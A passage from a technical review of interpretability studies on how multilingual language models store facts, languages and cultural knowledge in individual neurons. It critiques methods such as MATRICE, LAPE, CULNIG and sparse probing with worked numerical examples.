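| Found in one language, tested in the other | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
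| Language-independent neurons | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| Each language's neurons in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

The first row comes closest to a test that removes English neurons and asks in Chinese. Its scores are only slightly above 2, so neurons found in one language affected the same fact in the other language little more than they affected an unrelated fact. This is evidence against a simple shared store. The language-independent neurons were much more selective in Chinese but barely selective in English, where changing each language's neurons in turn worked better. Chen and colleagues emphasise the Chinese results, but a shared store should produce a clear effect in both languages.

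However, a Chinese answer that survives doesn't prove that the model stores a separate Chinese copy of the fact. The same researchers found pairs of neurons where removing either one does little damage but removing both does a lot. They also found such pairs in models trained on a single language, so a model can have more than one route to a fact for reasons unrelated to translation.

### Weighing uncertainty across wordings and languages

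That search used one wording per fact in each of two languages. *One Mind, Many Tongues*, by many of the same researchers, extends it to seven languages with a method called MATRICE. Its new dataset, RML-LAMA, contains 7,849 facts from eight relations in Chinese, English, French, Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean. Each fact has three or four wordings in most of the languages, for a total of more than 170,000 prompts. Claude 3 Opus wrote the additional wordings.

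MATRICE favours neurons whose attribution is both high and consistent:

score = β₁ × mean − β₂ × standard deviation

The weights β₁ and β₂ are the researchers' choice. They apply a formula of this kind first to the wordings within a language and then to the languages. Here is the second step for two neurons with invented scores and both weights set to 1:

| Neuron | Chinese | English | Korean | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
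|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

An intersection would exclude both neurons, A and B, at a threshold of 0.75 and include both at 0.3. MATRICE ranks A above B because A contributes about equally in all three languages.

Between the two steps, the method rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. The printed formula uses each neuron's lowest and highest scores across the languages. That would discard the size of the neuron's contribution, and with only two languages every neuron would get one 0 and one 1. The researchers may instead have rescaled all the neurons' scores within each language, which would avoid the problem.

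They tested m-BERT, mGPT, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The last few layers again contained a higher share of the selected neurons, though the three GPT-style models also had some in their shallow and middle layers. Setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer across the languages, and doubling their activations raised it. Using only one wording per fact reduced these effects to 83–87% of their full size. Replacing the comparison across languages with a plain intersection reduced them to 91–94%, so most of the benefit came from using several wordings.

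Next, the researchers edited the selected neurons' weights to replace one answer with another, using the English word for the new answer, and tested the models in all seven languages:

| Model | New answer given | With random neurons | Unrelated answers unchanged | With random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m-BERT | 51.1% | 32.9% | 8.5% | 5.6% |
| mGPT | 58.8% | 37.8% | 9.7% | 6.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 67.6% | 43.4% | 11.2% | 7.4% |
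| LLaMA3-8B | 71.7% | 46.1% | 11.9% | 7.8% |

MATRICE clearly beats choosing neurons at random, and the edits often carry over from English to the other languages. But the edits also changed about nine out of ten answers to unrelated questions, which the researchers attribute to the large number of neurons they had to edit. These results are weak evidence that the neurons hold a particular fact, because an edit that made the model answer "England" to everything would also appear to work in every language.

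### How thresholds and languages change an intersection

A simpler method skips attribution and keeps the neurons that are often active in every language. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*, counted how often each neuron's activation was above zero on about 100,000 factual English sentences and their Chinese translations. For each language, they kept the neurons whose count exceeded a chosen fraction of the highest count in their layer. The neurons kept for both languages are the language-agnostic factual neurons. Most were in the middle layers and the last layer, with peaks at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 of Qwen2-7B.

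This method uses no negative set, so a neuron that is active on almost any text will pass in both languages. The number of shared neurons also depends heavily on the threshold. When the researchers used the method to edit individual facts in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, they got these results:

| Threshold | Shared neurons per layer | Share of the layer | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,046 | 98.0% | 74.9 |
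| 0.1 | 9,738 | 67.9% | 74.9 |
| 0.5 | 1,933 | 13.5% | 73.3 |
| 0.9 | 223 | 1.6% | 50.6 |

Someone could use the first row to argue that two languages share nearly everything, and the last row to argue that they share very little. For their main results, Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1, which meant changing two-thirds of the neurons in each of these layers. On the editing score, which averages several measures of success, random sets of the same size scored 74.7 and changing every neuron in the layers scored 74.9, so finding the shared neurons added almost nothing. But random sets this large must contain about two-thirds of the "right" neurons. Random sets of 223 neurons would be a better comparison.

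The number of languages matters too. If a neuron passes the threshold in each language with probability p, independently of the others, it passes in all L languages with probability p^L:

| Languages | Useful neuron, p = 0.8 | Useless neuron, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 25% |
| 7 | 21% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 7% | 0.02% |

With two languages and a loose threshold, a quarter of the irrelevant neurons appear to be shared. Using twelve languages removes nearly all of these, but it also removes 93% of the neurons that do serve every language. A smaller intersection across more languages therefore doesn't show that the model shares fewer neurons between languages. Real languages are also not independent, and neurons that are active on all text pass the threshold no matter how many languages we add.

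*Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models* reports that some knowledge neurons are shared by as many as ten languages, which is hard to explain by chance unless the thresholds are very loose. It interprets these shared neurons as part of a "partially unified" system for retrieving facts, but finds that some knowledge neurons encode particular entities while others are polysemantic. If the neurons shared by all ten languages are mostly polysemantic, they may serve a general function rather than store facts.

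A loose threshold for selecting neurons inflates every overlap, so it helps to compare overlaps within the same model. *Language Representation Projection* (2023) found that the Chinese and English knowledge neurons in m-BERT overlapped considerably more for the same relation than for different relations. Neurons that are active on every input would have raised both overlaps, so they don't explain the difference. Moving the model's internal vectors for Chinese text closer to those for English increased the overlap further.

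### Concepts converge during training

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) followed BLOOM-560m through training to see when languages might begin to share units. They used the expert-unit method of Suau and colleagues. They took 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", translated each concept's English example sentences into the model's other languages, and ranked the feed-forward neurons by AP in each language.

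Early in training, the neuron rankings for different languages had little in common. By the last checkpoints, any two languages shared roughly 83 of the top 500 neurons for a concept. The model has about 100,000 neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share only two or three. Rankings tended to be more similar for languages with the same script, but they were also similar for Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, which shared strings can't explain because each of these languages has its own script.

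The overlap was highest in layers 10 to 17 of 24 and fell towards the end, whereas Chen and colleagues found their language-independent neurons in the last layers. The methods may account for the difference, since AP measures how well a unit detects a concept and attribution measures how much it promotes an answer. Sharing can also occur much earlier. Yona and colleagues linked a neuron in layer 1 of Qwen2.5-7B to Paris in several scripts.

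Riemenschneider and Frank also clamped the top 500 neurons for a concept to their median activations on Spanish text about it, then had the model write without a prompt. After 10,000 training steps, clamping the neurons for "earthquake" produced Spanish text about tremors and volcanoes. After 400,000 steps, it produced mostly English text, including a report of strong earthquakes in Japan. The neurons still determined the topic but no longer the language. Clamping neurons selected on Swahili text never produced Swahili.

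The researchers propose that limited capacity forces a model to compress separate representations into shared ones. The timing fits that explanation, and BLOOM-7B1 shows the same trends. But if capacity is the cause, larger models should share less, so comparing sharing across many model sizes would be a stronger test. A neuron for earthquakes is also easier to share across languages than a fact, which has to link a particular subject to a particular answer.

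Ablation adds some causal evidence. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* found a very small set of parameters whose removal harms performance in all languages. These parameters could be a shared store of knowledge, but removing Ji and colleagues' keystone neurons would produce the same result, since the model can't answer in any language without them.

### When the question fails in Italian

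A shared store of facts is useful only if the model can retrieve them when questioned in each language. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, studied two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Anna Faris?" Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian. They wanted to know whether the model lacks the facts in Italian or fails to use them.

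Researchers compared a model's English and Italian runs. They used gradients to estimate how far each neuron or attention head would move the Italian answer towards the right one if given its English activation. They then worked backwards from the most important components to those that influenced them. Across 100 questions, many important neurons were the same in different languages. One neuron in layer 24 promotes both "Washington" and its Chinese name, "华盛顿", so even a late neuron can serve two languages. Seven of the ten most important attention heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic.

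In the Anna Faris example, the same attention head picks up information linked to America when the question is in English and to Canada when it is in Italian. Amplifying the America neurons tenfold and suppressing the Canada neurons changed the Italian answer to "Washington". Sun and colleagues conclude that the facts are present in shared neurons but that attention fails to route the question to them.

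The intervention shows that the model can produce the right answer in Italian, but not that it links Anna Faris to America when reading Italian, because the researchers supplied that link by amplifying the neurons. Amplifying the same neurons might also produce "Washington" for a Canadian actor. Confusing the two countries explains only part of the mistake, since Toronto isn't the capital of Canada.

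The researchers then trained only the 40 most important heads on 2,000 Japanese questions that the model had answered correctly in English but not in Japanese. For comparison, they also trained the 100 lowest-ranked heads:

| Heads trained | Japanese | English | Italian | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 23.0% | 20.0% | 15.3% |
| Top 40 | 20.3% | 27.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
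| Bottom 100 | 17.1% | 26.7% | 21.5% | 17.6% |

Training on Japanese also improved the other languages, which is good evidence that the languages share some of the mechanisms for answering these questions. But the lowest-ranked heads provided about two-thirds of the average gain, so the improvement depends much less on finding the right heads than the diagnosis suggests. Poor routing may explain some of the gap between English and Japanese, but accuracy remained low in every language, and the model fails on most of these questions even in English.

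### Facts known in one language only

Von Rad and colleagues could run their ablation test only on facts that a model knows in both languages. Those facts may be the most likely to be shared between languages, so the results could overstate how much a model shares in general. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) distinguishes independent, shared and transferred knowledge. Any of the three could produce correct answers in both languages, so correct answers alone don't show where the model's knowledge of a fact came from.

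When a model answers in English but fails in Finnish, it may not connect the Finnish name or wording to the right subject, it may retrieve the fact but fail to express it in Finnish, or it may have stored the fact in units that only English text activates. The uneven country maps across languages could also have any of these causes.

*One Mind, Many Tongues* reports an attempt to recover such facts. The researchers collected questions that the models got wrong in Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese or Korean, and doubled the activations of each question's MATRICE neurons. LLaMA3 correctly answered what Istanbul Airport is named after in English, but not in any of these four languages. Doubling the activations corrected all four answers. On the Finnish questions about membership of organisations, accuracy rose from zero to 45%.

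Random neurons did worse, so the choice of neurons matters. However, MATRICE finds neurons by measuring what raises the probability of the correct answer, in Finnish as well as in English. Because the method uses the correct answer to choose which neurons to amplify, it would have some success even if the model had never linked the question to that answer. A stricter test would select the neurons from the English question alone, set them to their English activations while the model reads the Finnish question, and repeat this with the neurons for a different airport. If only the right airport's neurons produced the answer, the fact would be available in Finnish, but the model would have failed to retrieve it from the question. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the English neurons might depend on other units that are inactive when the model reads Finnish.

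## Can knowledge of a country be separated from its language?

Text about Korea is often in Korean, so a unit that seems to detect Korea may only detect the language. Suppose a researcher takes Korean newspapers as the positive set and Peruvian newspapers as the negative set. A unit that responds to the Korean alphabet would get an AP of 1, whatever the articles were about. Telling the possible explanations apart takes four kinds of text:

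| What the unit responds to | Korea, in Korean | Korea, in Spanish | Peru, in Korean | Peru, in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Korean language | High | Low | High | Low |
| The country | High | High | Low | Low |
| Korean phrases about the country | High | Low | Low | Low |

The newspapers supply only the first and last columns, where all three rows are the same.

Faisal and Anastasopoulos avoided the simplest form of this problem by using the same language for the positive and negative sentences within each dataset. But BLOOM sometimes changed language after a country cue, so its country units may overlap with its language units. To check this, we first need a way to find the language units.

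### The highest and the lowest scorers

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) applied the AP method of Suau and colleagues to whole languages. They took 500 texts in each of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese) and used one language as the positive set and the other five as the negative set. They studied XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2 models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters. Like Suau and colleagues, they ranked units in the attention layers as well as neurons.

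They used a unit's average activation in each text instead of its largest, because language is present at every token. They also kept the 1,000 units with the lowest AP along with the 1,000 with the highest, because a unit can identify a language by being less active on it. With 500 positive texts out of 3,000, a unit that carries no information about the language has an AP of about 0.17. A unit that is less active on every French text than on any non-French text identifies French perfectly, but its AP is about 0.09, the lowest possible.

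To test the units, they clamped them to their median activations on the target language and had each model write 100 texts without a prompt. The table gives the share of texts in the target language, averaged over the six languages:

| Units clamped | XGLM-564M | BLOOM-1.7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| Highest 1,000 | 80.3% | 55.0% | 15.3% |
| Lowest 1,000 | 38.5% | 59.5% | 20.5% |
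| Both | 88.3% | 92.7% | 35.7% |

Clamping both groups also clamps twice as many units, so clamping the 2,000 highest scorers would be a fairer comparison. But the lowest scorers clearly matter. In BLOOM, clamping only the highest scorers for Chinese reduced the share of Chinese texts from 6% to 1%, while clamping only the lowest raised it to 89%. The country maps used only top-ranked units, so they may have missed low scorers that matter.

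In the smallest XGLM model, any two languages shared less than 5% of their 2,000 units. The overlap is low partly because the negatives for each language included texts in the other languages. A unit equally active on French and Spanish has an AP of only about 0.5 for French, because half the texts at the top of its ranking are Spanish. Units that respond only to French will therefore displace it from the 2,000.

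The confound also appears in reverse, though only in a single sample. With the units selected for Spanish clamped and no prompt, XGLM generated a list of countries where people speak Spanish, including Chile, Colombia, Paraguay, Uruguay and Bolivia.

### Entropy across languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, proposed a method that compares all the languages at once. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and counted how often each feed-forward neuron had an activation above zero. If p₁ is the share of tokens in language 1 that activate the neuron, and there are L languages, then

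q₁ = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_L)

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q_L ln q_L)

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. It is zero if the neuron is active in only one language, and ln L if it is equally active in all of them. Here are four invented neurons and three languages:

| Neuron | Korean | English | Spanish | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
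| C | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| D | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.28 |

For neuron A, the shares q are 0.9375, 0.03125 and 0.03125, which gives a LAPE of 0.28. Neuron D has the same shares, and so the same LAPE, but is almost never active. Tang and his co-authors therefore required a neuron's activation probability to exceed a threshold in at least one language (0.515 in the largest Llama 2 model), and then kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE.

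LAPE and the AP method can classify neuron C differently. The neuron does not activate on Korean text, so it could be among the lowest-scoring neurons that Kojima and colleagues keep for Korean, but LAPE could assign it only to English and Spanish. LAPE also does not take the size of activations into account, so it cannot detect a language difference in a neuron whose activation falls from 3 to 1 whenever the text is Korean.

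In Llama 2 70B, the method found about 23,000 language-specific neurons. English had only 836, while each of the six other languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model's dominant language needs fewer of these neurons. Another possible reason is that English names and phrases appear in text in many languages, which would raise the entropy of neurons that respond to English.

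The neurons are necessary for fluent output. Setting the French neurons to zero lowered GPT-4's average rating of the model's French answers from 4.19 to 2.50 on a ten-point scale. But the rating of the model's Spanish answers also fell, from 3.51 to 2.29, so these neurons were far from exclusive to French. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, probably because the two languages share many characters.

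One example hints that content can survive the loss of a language. When asked in Simplified Chinese about standing on the summit of Everest, the model with its Chinese neurons set to zero still described a climber's excitement, but in a mixture of Traditional characters and English.

### Language neurons in newer models

Both 2024 studies found most language units in the first and last layers. The usual interpretation is that early layers convert each language into a shared form and late layers convert the result back into words. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) repeated the LAPE search with 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and two Aya Expanse models, but found few language neurons in the early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, they were concentrated in layers 17 to 28. The researchers suggest that their results differ from the earlier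 ones because of differences in architecture or training data.

They also found far more sharing between related languages than Kojima and colleagues had. Swedish and Danish had 290 neurons in common, more than two-thirds of each language's total. Chinese, Hindi and Tibetan had more neurons of their own and shared few with languages written in the Latin alphabet. Tibetan had 1,492 neurons and English had 61, again the fewest.

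Because of this sharing, a neuron's label can depend on which languages a study includes. A neuron that is equally active in Danish, Swedish and Norwegian has a LAPE of at least 1.10 if all three are included. If Danish is the only Scandinavian language included, the same neuron can have a LAPE near zero and look specific to Danish. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their score is relative to the languages compared.

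Gurgurov and colleagues also tested a gentler way to switch languages. They added each neuron's average activation for the target language to its current activation, whereas earlier researchers had replaced the activation with a fixed value. They asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions in each language while suppressing the neurons for that language and boosting those for another. At the largest setting, the model answered in the chosen language 55.4% of the time with adding and 42.8% with replacing. When they suppressed the English neurons, the model answered some English questions in Spanish, French or Russian.

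### Subtracting the language

If language neurons can be identified separately, a researcher can exclude them from the neurons associated with a country and see which remain. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* takes this approach with MUREL, a collection of 69 datasets containing 85.2 million tokens. MUREL covers six cultures, each in its own language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. The texts include proverbs, idioms, poems, rules of etiquette and survey answers about values, which are rewritten as statements such as "family is important in my life".

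The researchers computed the same entropy as LAPE, but over the six cultures instead of over languages, and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest values. From this set they excluded each culture's language neurons, which they had identified separately on Wikipedia text. On average across four models, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, which the researchers call "pure" culture neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting the pure culture neurons to zero raised perplexity on MUREL text by 76.3% as much as setting all the culture neurons to zero.

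The accuracy of the subtraction depends on the list of language neurons, however. That list also uses a 1% cut-off, so a neuron that responds to Danish but narrowly misses the cut-off will count as purely cultural. A second problem is that Wikipedia articles rarely address the reader as "you", while the dialogues and proverbs in MUREL often do. A neuron that responds to the Danish word for "you" could therefore be missing from the language list and be mistaken for a culture neuron. Measuring perplexity can't reveal either mistake, because removing a neuron for Danish grammar also makes Danish text about customs harder to predict.

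The researchers report that no neuron was specific to all six cultures. Their method almost guaranteed this result, because it selects the neurons with the lowest entropy, and a neuron equally active for every culture has the highest possible entropy.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, tried to reproduce the result with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B. Subtracting the language neurons left only 60 of 412 culture neurons for Danish and 80 of 477 for German, and removing the remaining neurons had little effect on perplexity for any culture. The researchers suspect that most of the original culture neurons were language neurons. However, the original experiment used the model without instruction tuning and perhaps inputs of a different length.

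Yamamoto and colleagues also asked the model questions about each culture in English. Removing the MUREL neurons, with or without the subtraction, did not significantly change its accuracy. If those neurons held knowledge of Denmark or China independently of language, accuracy in English should have fallen too. This is better evidence against the subtraction than the failure to reproduce the perplexity results.

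### Asking about every country in English

Yamamoto and colleagues developed an alternative called CULNIG, which uses English questions for every country when it selects neurons, so language can't distinguish one country from another. The questions come from BLEnD, a benchmark about everyday life in 16 places, and have four possible answers. One asks for a common snack for preschool children in the UK. CULNIG scores a neuron by its effect on the probability of the correct answer:

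score = activation × slope of the probability at that activation

This is a one-step version of the integrated gradients used to find knowledge neurons. The method takes the largest score across the tokens of each question and sums these scores over the questions, giving more weight to questions the model answers confidently.

Two controls remove neurons that help for reasons other than cultural knowledge. In the first, the model sees the four options without the question, and the researchers subtract a neuron's score on this version from its score on the full one. This removes neurons that help the model choose among letters. The second control uses CountryRC, a set of short passages with questions whose answer is always a country named in the text. In one passage, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, only one company replies, and the question asks where Matthew went. Answering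 these questions takes no cultural knowledge, so the researchers discard the 1% of neurons that score highest on them.

The second control was essential in two of the six models. Without it, removing the selected neurons reduced accuracy on new CountryRC passages from 100% to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and from 100% to 0.13% in phi-4. With it, accuracy stayed at 96% and 100%, respectively. But the control may exclude part of the mechanism that the researchers want to find. A neuron that responds to the name "Korea" early in the model, like those found by Yona and colleagues, could be the first step in recalling anything about the country.

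CULNIG first looks for neurons that matter for all 16 places. It selects 8,087 units in Gemma 3 12B and 4,268 in Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.7% of the units searched in each. Removing them had these effects on accuracy:

| Test | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life in 16 places | 64.2% | 37.9% | 60.2% | 32.2% |
| Cultural knowledge of 45 countries | 78.1% | 62.0% | 70.5% | 36.9% |
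| Etiquette | 58.5% | 52.0% | 47.7% | 37.7% |
| General common sense | 79.7% | 75.1% | 76.7% | 52.0% |
| Judging whether a text answers a question | 75.4% | 72.8% | 64.4% | 48.6% |
| Recognising paraphrases | 78.0% | 78.7% | 73.9% | 69.4% |

The first row uses questions about education, family and holidays, but the researchers selected the neurons using questions about food, work and sport, so the neurons affect more than the topics used to find them. In Gemma, the damage was mostly limited to culture, and the same intervention on random neurons did almost none. In Llama, general common sense fell by nearly 25 points, almost as much as knowledge of everyday life, so the neurons found there were much less specific to culture.

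The researchers chose the cut-offs that produce the 0.7%, but they also tested looser ones. Tripling the share of feed-forward neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy on everyday life by less than three more points and on general common sense by six, so the additional neurons had little to do with culture in particular.

The most relevant test used short-answer questions in each country's own language. Removing the neurons that CULNIG had found in English lowered Gemma's accuracy from 51.1% to 42.8%, while removing random neurons lowered it to 49.1%. Some of the neurons that help Gemma answer questions about a culture therefore do so in more than one language. The researchers did not run this test with the neurons for a single country.

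Taking the largest score over tokens, rather than the average, was crucial. With averaging, removing the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on everyday life only from 64.2% to 59.5%. Every word of a Korean text is in Korean, but a question about Korean snacks may have only one or two words that matter. Methods that count activity over all tokens, including LAPE and its cultural version, are therefore better suited to finding neurons for languages than for countries.

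### Which other countries are affected

To find neurons for one country, Yamamoto and his co-authors selected a smaller set in the same way and standardised each neuron's score across the 16 places. They dropped any neuron whose score for the country was less than half a standard deviation above its average. This left between 2,101 and 3,041 neurons per country in Gemma. They then removed each set and ranked the 16 places from the largest loss of accuracy to the smallest. The ranks below are averages over six models:

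| Neurons removed | Rank of the country itself | Next most affected |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.0 | Spain (3.7) |
| Indonesia | 1.2 | West Java (2.0) |
| Iran | 3.5 | Indonesia (4.0) |
| Mexico | 1.2 | Spain (3.8) |
| South Korea | 1.0 | China (4.3) |
| Spain | 2.0 | UK (3.2) |
| UK | 1.2 | Spain (3.2) |
| US | 1.7 | UK (5.7) |

In every case, removing a country's neurons harms answers about that country the most on average. The researchers conclude that these neurons also support knowledge of related cultures, and the link between Indonesia and West Java, which is part of Indonesia, is convincing. The evidence for a link between Mexico and Spain is weaker than it looks. Spain also ranks second when the researchers remove the neurons for China or the UK, so answers about Spain may just be easy to disrupt. When they remove Mexico's neurons, Indonesia's average rank is 4.0, almost the same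 as Spain's, even though Indonesia has no comparable connection to Mexico.

The two Koreas share a language but differ greatly in everyday life. After the researchers removed South Korea's neurons, North Korea's average rank was 6.5, behind China, Indonesia, Spain and Mexico. If South Korea's neurons were really Korean-language neurons, we might expect North Korea to rank next. However, the strongest of South Korea's neurons in Gemma also had high scores on questions about North Korea.

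### Seven Spanish-speaking countries

Comparing countries that share a language is a stricter test of whether neurons are specific to a country. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in models that answer questions about images. It uses CVQA, a benchmark of photographs and multiple-choice questions from many countries, with every question in English.

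In their main experiment, with 25 cultural groups, they scored each neuron by its highest activation probability across the groups minus its second-highest. They then set the top 1% of neurons for each group to zero. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on questions about the same group and by 0.6 points on questions about other groups. In LLaVA, the drops were 1.4 and 0.6 points.

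An entropy score like LAPE did much worse at separating cultures. In all three models, removing the neurons it selected affected the target group and the others nearly equally. These models answer questions about pictures, so the comparison with MUREL is indirect, but the result adds to the suspicion that the entropy method worked with MUREL because each culture had its own language.

Zhao and colleagues then compared Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Spain and Uruguay in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Removing a country's own neurons lowered accuracy by 6.8 points for Mexico, 5.1 for Chile and 2.3 for Uruguay, and by less for the rest. The samples are small, so Mexico's drop is 11 questions out of 162 and Chile's is six out of 117. About 14 of Chile's answers changed, and if each change were as likely to help as to harm, a net loss of six would not be surprising. In a similar test on India, removing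 the neurons for Marathi raised accuracy on Marathi questions by four points, which suggests that random variation can be this large. Mexico's drop is harder to attribute to chance, though as the largest of seven results it is also the one most likely to be exaggerated by chance.

The share of answers that changed is more informative because it counts changes in both directions. Removing Chile's own neurons changed 12.0% of its answers, and removing Uruguay's changed 11.4%. Removing one Spanish-speaking country's neurons often changed between 7.5% and 12% of another's answers, whereas in the main experiment, removing one group's neurons changed only 4.3% of another group's answers on average, about the same as removing random neurons. Much of what these neurons respond to therefore seems to be shared by Spanish-speaking countries. That could include food, buildings and customs, but also Spanish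 words on signs, because asking every question in English does not remove all the Spanish from the pictures.

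## Is a single neuron the right unit?

Ranking units one at a time works well only if a model's features correspond to individual neurons. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "about Peru" or "in Spanish". If a model spreads the feature "about Peru" over many neurons that also respond to other things, a ranking may find no good unit for Peru even though the model represents the country well. Two other kinds of unit could avoid this problem: directions, which are weighted sums of many activations, and the learned features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

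### More features than neurons

Text has far more properties worth tracking than a layer has neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping activation patterns. If so, the average neuron must respond to more than one feature, which makes it polysemantic.

Take a layer of two neurons that represents three topics:

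| Topic of the sentence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tennis | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Peru | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A later neuron that adds the two activations and fires when the sum exceeds 3.5 detects Peru perfectly. If we rank 100 sentences on each topic by neuron 1's activation, all the jazz sentences come first, then Peru, then tennis, so neuron 1 has an average precision (AP) of 0.31 for Peru. Neuron 2 has the same AP, and a unit that ranked the sentences at random would score about 0.33. A search for Peru units would therefore discard both neurons, while a search for jazz or tennis units would find a perfect detector.

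Superposition causes interference between features. An article about a tennis player who loves jazz might activate both neurons at 3, and the later neuron would respond as if the article were about Peru. Superposition works only if features rarely occur together, or if the layer is large enough to keep their patterns nearly independent. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d. With the 5,120 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 Large, one active feature would disturb the reading of another by about 1.4% of its strength, and 100 active features by about 14%.

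The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model Inception v1, responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used it to argue that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. For example, if jazz gives two neurons activations of 1 and 1, and tennis gives them 1 and −1, neuron 1 responds to both topics. This happens because the features are not aligned with the neurons, even though the layer has as many neurons as features.

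### How many neurons does a feature need?

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses sparse probing to measure how many neurons it takes to detect a feature. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most k neurons from a layer. If the best probe with k = 1 does as well as one with k = 256, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature. If accuracy rises steeply with k, a ranking of single neurons would miss much of what the layer represents.

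There are too many possible sets of neurons to try them all, so they usually trained a probe on many neurons, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and retrained, repeating this with fewer neurons each time. For small sets, they could also use an algorithm that provably finds the best one. They trained probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out text.

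The early layers looked much like the two-neuron example. The researchers searched for neurons that respond to phrases such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many single neurons distinguished a phrase almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Two-word phrases suit superposition well because only one can end at any given token, so they can't interfere with one another.

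Inspecting only a neuron's strongest activations can hide the other phrases it responds to. Gurnee and colleagues recorded one neuron's activations over 10 billion tokens, and 16 of the top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", although the neuron also responds to "prime factors" and many other phrases.

Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to respond to a single broad property, such as text in French. Setting one French neuron to zero raised prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has over 40 times as many neurons. But the French neuron also responded to French names and to words in other languages that are strongly associated with France, so it mixes language with country. A neuron that the probes had linked to hockey players turned out to respond to Canada more generally.

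A feature that needs several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition. A model could represent "living female footballer" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football, each with a single clear meaning. It could also represent "South America" with a separate neuron for each country. Usually only one of the country neurons would be active at a time, whereas in superposition several polysemantic neurons are active together. Checking which neurons are active together can therefore distinguish the country neurons from superposition, but not the three footballer neurons, which are also active together.

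Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, though not for every kind of feature. Some facts about people had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. A larger model can also replace one general neuron with several specific ones, which makes the general feature harder to detect with a single neuron. All seven models belong to one family and are small by current standards, so these trends may not hold in other models.

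### Directions that track longitude

Ranking neurons by how well they detect each country is a poor way to find features that vary continuously, such as latitude and longitude. Suppose a neuron's activation rises steadily from west to east. Sentences about New Zealand would produce some of its highest activations, but sentences about Germany would fall in the middle, so its AP for Germany would be poor. The neuron would encode longitude but be an expert unit for hardly any country.

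In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for directions in activation space rather than single neurons. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 models, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear formula to predict the place's coordinates from it. On held-out places, the formula explained 88% of the variation in the 7-billion-parameter model and 91% in the 70-billion-parameter model. A nonlinear formula added at most two percentage points, so the information is available in linear form. For places within New York City, the linear formula explained only 22% to 36%.

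As Barenholtz's country-only predictor showed, a formula could do this well without any map in the model. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries. They measured error as the share of other places that the formula put closer to a place's true location than the place itself, so guessing would score 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The formula put the unseen countries in roughly the right direction but not the right position. They call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, and a set of broader features such as "in South America" could produce the same result.

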